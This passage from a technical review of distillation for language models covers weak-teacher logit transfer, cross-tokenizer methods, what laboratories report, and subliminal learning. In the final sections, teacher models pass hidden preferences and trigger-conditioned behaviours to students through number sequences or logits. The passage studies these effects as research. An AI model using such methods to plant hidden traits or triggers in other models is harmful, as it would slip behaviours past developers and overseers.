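| Qwen3-1.7B after reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | 16.2 | +9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.6 | +8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | 8.9 | +3.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | 0.6 | −1.0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that improvements from training on a task transfer well, while those from scale transfer weakly or not at all. The table supports this less strongly than it seems to. They count the last four pairs as differences in scale, but two of them had almost no gap to transfer, and the Qwen2.5 pair differs much more in generation than in size. That pair did about as well as the 1.7B model's reinforcement learning, which had a similar gap. This leaves one real test of scale, Qwen3-4B minus Qwen3-1.7B. Yu and colleagues tried the same pair on the same student and gained 4.7 points, so both groups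 found that it helps a little in mathematics. On code, Wu and colleagues found that it lowered the student's score by 2.6 points, while the 4B model's reinforcement learning raised it by 2.3.

The clearest failure was between model families. Shifts between Qwen3 models changed the scores of three Qwen2.5 students by only −2.5 to +2.7 points. When Wu and colleagues replaced the worse model with Qwen2.5-3B, the same students gained 2.3 to 6.7 points. They see this as a rescue of the transfer, but there is a simpler reading. At α = 1, the target can also be written as

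$$z_{\text{better}}+(z_{\text{base}}-z_{\text{worse}})$$

If the worse model resembles the student, the bracketed term is close to zero and the method becomes ordinary distillation from the better model. The better model here was much better than the students, so their success would then be weak evidence that a shift can transfer.

### Why pretraining is different

These methods assume that the student already has good predictions to preserve, but a student starting pretraining has none. Suppose it gives *tea*, *coffee* and *gravel* equal logits, while two small trained models both give *gravel* a much lower logit than the other two words. If the two models' logits are the same, their difference is zero, and the target leaves the probability of *gravel* at one third. Ordinary distillation from either model would correct this immediately. The knowledge that two weak models share is most of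 what a new student needs, though a capable student already has it.

W2S-OPD and Direct-OPD also limit the teacher's errors, but they rely on the student's starting version instead of the observed token, which works only if that version is good.

OPRD would be easier to adapt, because it needs only a gradient and a direction. Park and colleagues propose, but have not tested, using the shift between two checkpoints of a small model to rescale a larger model's ordinary pretraining gradient. The text would remain the only target, as it is for the output in Late-to-Early Training, so the small model's errors could misdirect the larger model's updates, but the larger model would not be trained to imitate them. Their guarantee that rescaling leaves the optimum unchanged covers the logits but not the network's weights, where changes from different tokens can cancel out.

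## Teachers from earlier generations and other model families

Lu and Liu trained all their teachers themselves, using the student's vocabulary and the same pool of text. If a laboratory wants to reuse last year's model or another developer's, the teacher and student may split text into tokens differently, or the laboratory may lack access to the teacher's logits. An older model may also pass on traits besides its knowledge of language.

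### One word, two splits

Logit distillation compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for the same token at the same place in the text. Suppose the teacher's vocabulary contains *coffee*, while the student builds the word from *cof* and *fee*. After "She poured herself a cup of", the teacher gives *coffee* 37.3%, but the student has no such token, so the KL divergence between their distributions is undefined. The positions also stop matching, because one token later the teacher has finished the word while the student has produced only *cof*.

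Vocabulary mismatches are common. *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation* (Boizard, El Haddad and colleagues, 2024) reports that Bloomz's tokenizer contained only 30% of Mistral's vocabulary. Even models in the same family can differ slightly. The 4B Gemma 3 model has 64 more output slots than the 1B model, so the experiments in *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) left out the extra slots and rescaled the teacher's remaining probabilities.

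The remedy that Boizard and colleagues propose, Universal Logit Distillation, ignores which token is which:

1. Sort each model's probabilities from highest to lowest.
2. Pad the shorter list with zeros.
3. Add up the absolute differences, rank by rank.
4. Add the result, suitably weighted, to the language modeling loss.

For the half-trained student in the tea example, the sum is 0.050 + 0.128 + 0.079 = 0.257. But a student that gave *coffee* 61.5% and *tea* 37.3%, the reverse of the teacher's preference, would have a loss of zero. The loss transfers how uncertain the teacher is, but not which words it is uncertain about. When Furlanello and colleagues shuffled the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes, which also destroys much of that information, less than half of the benefit remained. The method also pairs the two models' predictions by position number, so once the models split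 a word differently, it compares predictions about different places in the text.

### Comparing stretches of text

*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) solves the alignment problem by comparing whole stretches of text:

1. Split the text with both tokenizers and run both models on it.
2. Mark the places where both models have a token boundary. The text between two neighboring marks is a stretch.
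3. Multiply the probabilities of the tokens in each stretch, separately for each model.
4. Penalize the difference between the two products, treating each stretch as an event that either happens or doesn't.

If the document continues with *coffee*, the teacher's probability for the stretch is 0.373. A student that gives *cof* 0.25 and then *fee* 0.98 has a probability of 0.25 × 0.98 = 0.245. The loss is the KL divergence between the two yes-or-no distributions:

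$$0.373\,\ln\frac{0.373}{0.245}+0.627\,\ln\frac{0.627}{0.755}=0.040$$

The two probabilities are not always comparable, because a token can reveal something about what comes next. If a tokenizer has a token for "World", a text whose tokens end in "Worl" can't continue with "d", because the tokenizer would have used the "World" token instead. The method corrects for this by multiplying in the probability that the word ends there.

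The teacher now supplies one number per stretch of text instead of one for every token in the vocabulary. If the document continues with *tea*, the student learns how much probability the teacher gave *tea*, but not that *coffee* was the main alternative.

In one experiment, an 8B mathematics model based on Llama taught Gemma 2 2B. The student averaged 51.7% on two mathematics tests after training on text alone and 53.3% with likelihood matching added. The teacher scored 74.6%. The student's gain is modest, since each of its scores is uncertain by about 0.7 points. Two older cross-vocabulary methods did worse than training on text alone.

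### Translating the whole distribution

More recent methods try to keep the full distribution. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) matches tokens by spelling, moving each teacher token's probability to the longest student token that it begins with. In the example, the 37.3% for *coffee* goes to *cof*. At the student's next position, *fee* gets a target of nearly 1, which is *coffee*'s share of the teacher's probability for all words beginning with "cof".

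The translation needs a correction when one student token corresponds to several teacher tokens. The student had a single token for the marker that ends its reasoning, while a teacher split it into three. Hardly any single teacher token starts with the whole marker, so the plain translation would have taught the student never to stop reasoning. Wang and colleagues instead multiply the teacher's probabilities for the three successive tokens.

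Wang and colleagues tested the method with on-policy distillation into Qwen3.5-2B. It beat the best alternative by 3.7 to 6.6 points for each of three teachers, and closed between a third and 44% of the gap between student and teacher. One teacher was Qwen3-32B, from the generation before the student's. Relying on exact spelling can also cause problems. For one student-teacher pair, the student learned the teacher's way of splitting runs of spaces, and its pass rate on code fell from 49% to 9% until the researchers excluded those positions.

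*X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) matches the teacher's vocabulary to the student's with a table that training can refine. Adding a teacher with complementary strengths raised accuracy by another 1.3 points. *CSD* (2026) compares the models over continuations that represent the same text. With Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini as teachers of 1B Llama and Gemma students, it beat X-Token by 0.7 to 5.4 points and also outperformed distillation from a teacher that shares the student's tokenizer.

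Differences in vocabulary are therefore no longer a serious barrier. But most of these teachers were much larger than their students, so the experiments are weak evidence that a *worse* model from another family would help. Imperfect translation between vocabularies would also add error to that model's already poor predictions.

A laboratory could also convert the old teacher to the new vocabulary first, so that ordinary logit distillation would work without further translation. Likelihood matching can convert the teacher through self-distillation, with the original model as teacher and a copy with the new tokenizer as student. The converted teacher would be slightly weaker. When switched to Qwen's tokenizer, Llama 3.2 3B fell from 59.3 to 58.6 on a set of benchmarks, and Gemma 2 2B fell from 58.0 to 55.1.

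### Getting the logits

Anyone who can run a model with public weights can compute all its logits, but commercial interfaces usually provide less. *A Systematic Study of Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Generation* (2023) reports that OpenAI's interface then returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. These usually added up to nearly 1 but left out the rare alternatives. When only text is available, the student has to learn from that. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) does this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, using only the solutions they write.

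Developers can use their own models' logits without these limits, apart from the storage problem described earlier. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek avoids that problem by saving the teacher's last hidden state at each position and recomputing the logits from it during training. This requires the teacher's output layer, so it doesn't work for a model whose weights are secret.

### What laboratories report

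Google trained the 2B and 9B models in *Gemma 2* on a larger model's logits throughout pretraining, and trained the 27B model without distillation. In a trial run over 500 billion tokens, a 7B teacher raised a 2B student's average on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models of up to 27 billion parameters, all trained with distillation. There is no larger Gemma 3 model that could have taught the 27B model. Its teacher might have been an older model or, just as plausibly, one of Google's much larger Gemini models.

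Meta used the logits of its 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 models to train the 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2. The teachers were slightly older than the students but far larger.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) calls its method "strong-to-weak distillation". Six smaller models first trained on text generated by larger ones, then learned on-policy from the logits of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, which belong to the same generation as the students. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) uses the same method for models that also take images as input.

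DeepSeek-V4 comes closer to same-level distillation. After pretraining, DeepSeek used finetuning and reinforcement learning to make more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding. A single student then learned from the logits of all the specialists on text the student had written. Each specialist is better than the student in its own field, but not necessarily in others.

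Lu and Liu write that industrial models increasingly rely on "both weaker and stronger" teachers from previous generations or other families, citing reports on Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. This is true of training on text that teachers generate, but the reports don't support it for logits. Alibaba used Qwen2.5 models to write part of the pretraining text for Qwen3, a better family. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on text from R1, a much stronger model from a different family. Every logit teacher the reports identify is larger than its student or better at the task it teaches, and none is a weaker model from an earlier generation.

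### Errors and outdated knowledge

A student can learn an old teacher's errors along with its useful predictions, including facts that have gone out of date. Suppose a country has elected a new president since the teacher was trained. Where a document names the president, the teacher gives the old name a probability of 95% and the new name 1%, while every recent document has the new name. If the teacher's weight α is 0.2, the old name gets 0.2 × 0.95 = 19% of the student's target. At α = 0.5 it gets 47.5%, and above about α = 0.52 it is more probable in the target than the new name.

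This error is part of the bias $b^2$ from the noise argument, so more text doesn't remove it, and it affects exactly the facts a new model is supposed to update. The damage should be smaller in practice, because the teacher can copy the new name once it has appeared in a document. Dropping the teacher partway through training would also let the student correct the error by learning from the text alone. These conclusions follow from the loss function, and experiments would be needed to measure the size of the effect in a real model.

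### Hidden traits

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher can pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarizes the experiment. For example, a model told to love cats writes continuations of number sequences, and a second model trains on those continuations. The second model also tends to prefer cats when asked about animals. The effect was most reliable when both models came from the same original model.

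There is a mathematical reason for this. Let both models start from the same weights, and let some training change the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, their outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to the weights. One step of training the student to match those outputs, with squared loss and learning rate $\epsilon$, moves its weights by $\epsilon J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

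$$\Delta\cdot\epsilon J^{\top}J\Delta=\epsilon\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0$$

So the step never points away from the teacher's change, even if the input is a list of numbers and the change was about cats. The argument applies only to a single small step, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that the alignment continues over many steps in a small network trained on handwritten digits.

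This argument requires the teacher and student to share an initialization, not just an architecture. An architecture fixes how many weights there are and how they connect. An initialization is the list of starting values, which for a finetuned model are the weights of its pretrained base. Two networks with the same architecture but different random initializations may use the same weight for unrelated purposes, so a weight change that creates a love of cats in one need not do so in the other. DeepSeek's specialists share an initialization with their student if they come from the same base. A new model trained from random weights does not share one with last year's model, even if their architectures are identical.

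### Later evidence

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether shared initialization is necessary. They gave small Pythia models a preference for an animal, used them to write number sequences, and trained other models on the sequences. The table shows how often a student gave the animal's name a higher probability than any control did, and the median rise in those cases.

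| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

(Models that an earlier project had released as having different initializations turned out to share one, so the team had to train new ones.)

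Traits can therefore pass between unrelated models, but they pass only weakly through number sequences. The strongest cases often required training the student for so long that its general language ability declined.

Transfer through logits was more consistent. In on-policy distillation on ordinary text, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters passed it to students up to 17 times its size. Much of this is easier to explain than transfer through number sequences, because removing a topic from the training text doesn't remove it from the teacher's logits. Even where the text never mentions an animal, the teacher can give *bear* a little extra probability, and the student trains on that directly. When Tang, Anand and Paulo removed animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply,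 and it almost disappeared from the 160-million-parameter model to one with 410 million.

Models with the same base can pass on skills and conditional behaviors as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a random neural network, a skill no model could have learned from its pretraining text. The predictions of a student that matched the teacher's logits on unrelated words explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. A student trained on the teacher's sampled words explained none. In another experiment, a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on this teacher's logits for number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names.

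Researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on how the student is trained. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found the effect only with LoRA, and another paper is titled *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). But Tang, Anand and Paulo also observed it when they updated all the weights of a small Pythia model. The disagreement matters here because pretraining updates every weight.

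The shared-initialization argument doesn't apply when a new model learns from an old one's logits, but direct transfer through the probabilities is still possible. Using the teacher only early in training might not prevent this transfer. In the Pythia experiments, students taken from step 2,000 of pretraining acquired almost no preference, but those taken from step 4,000 could acquire one. Step 4,000 is 3% of the way through the full run, while SALT keeps its teacher for the first 17%.
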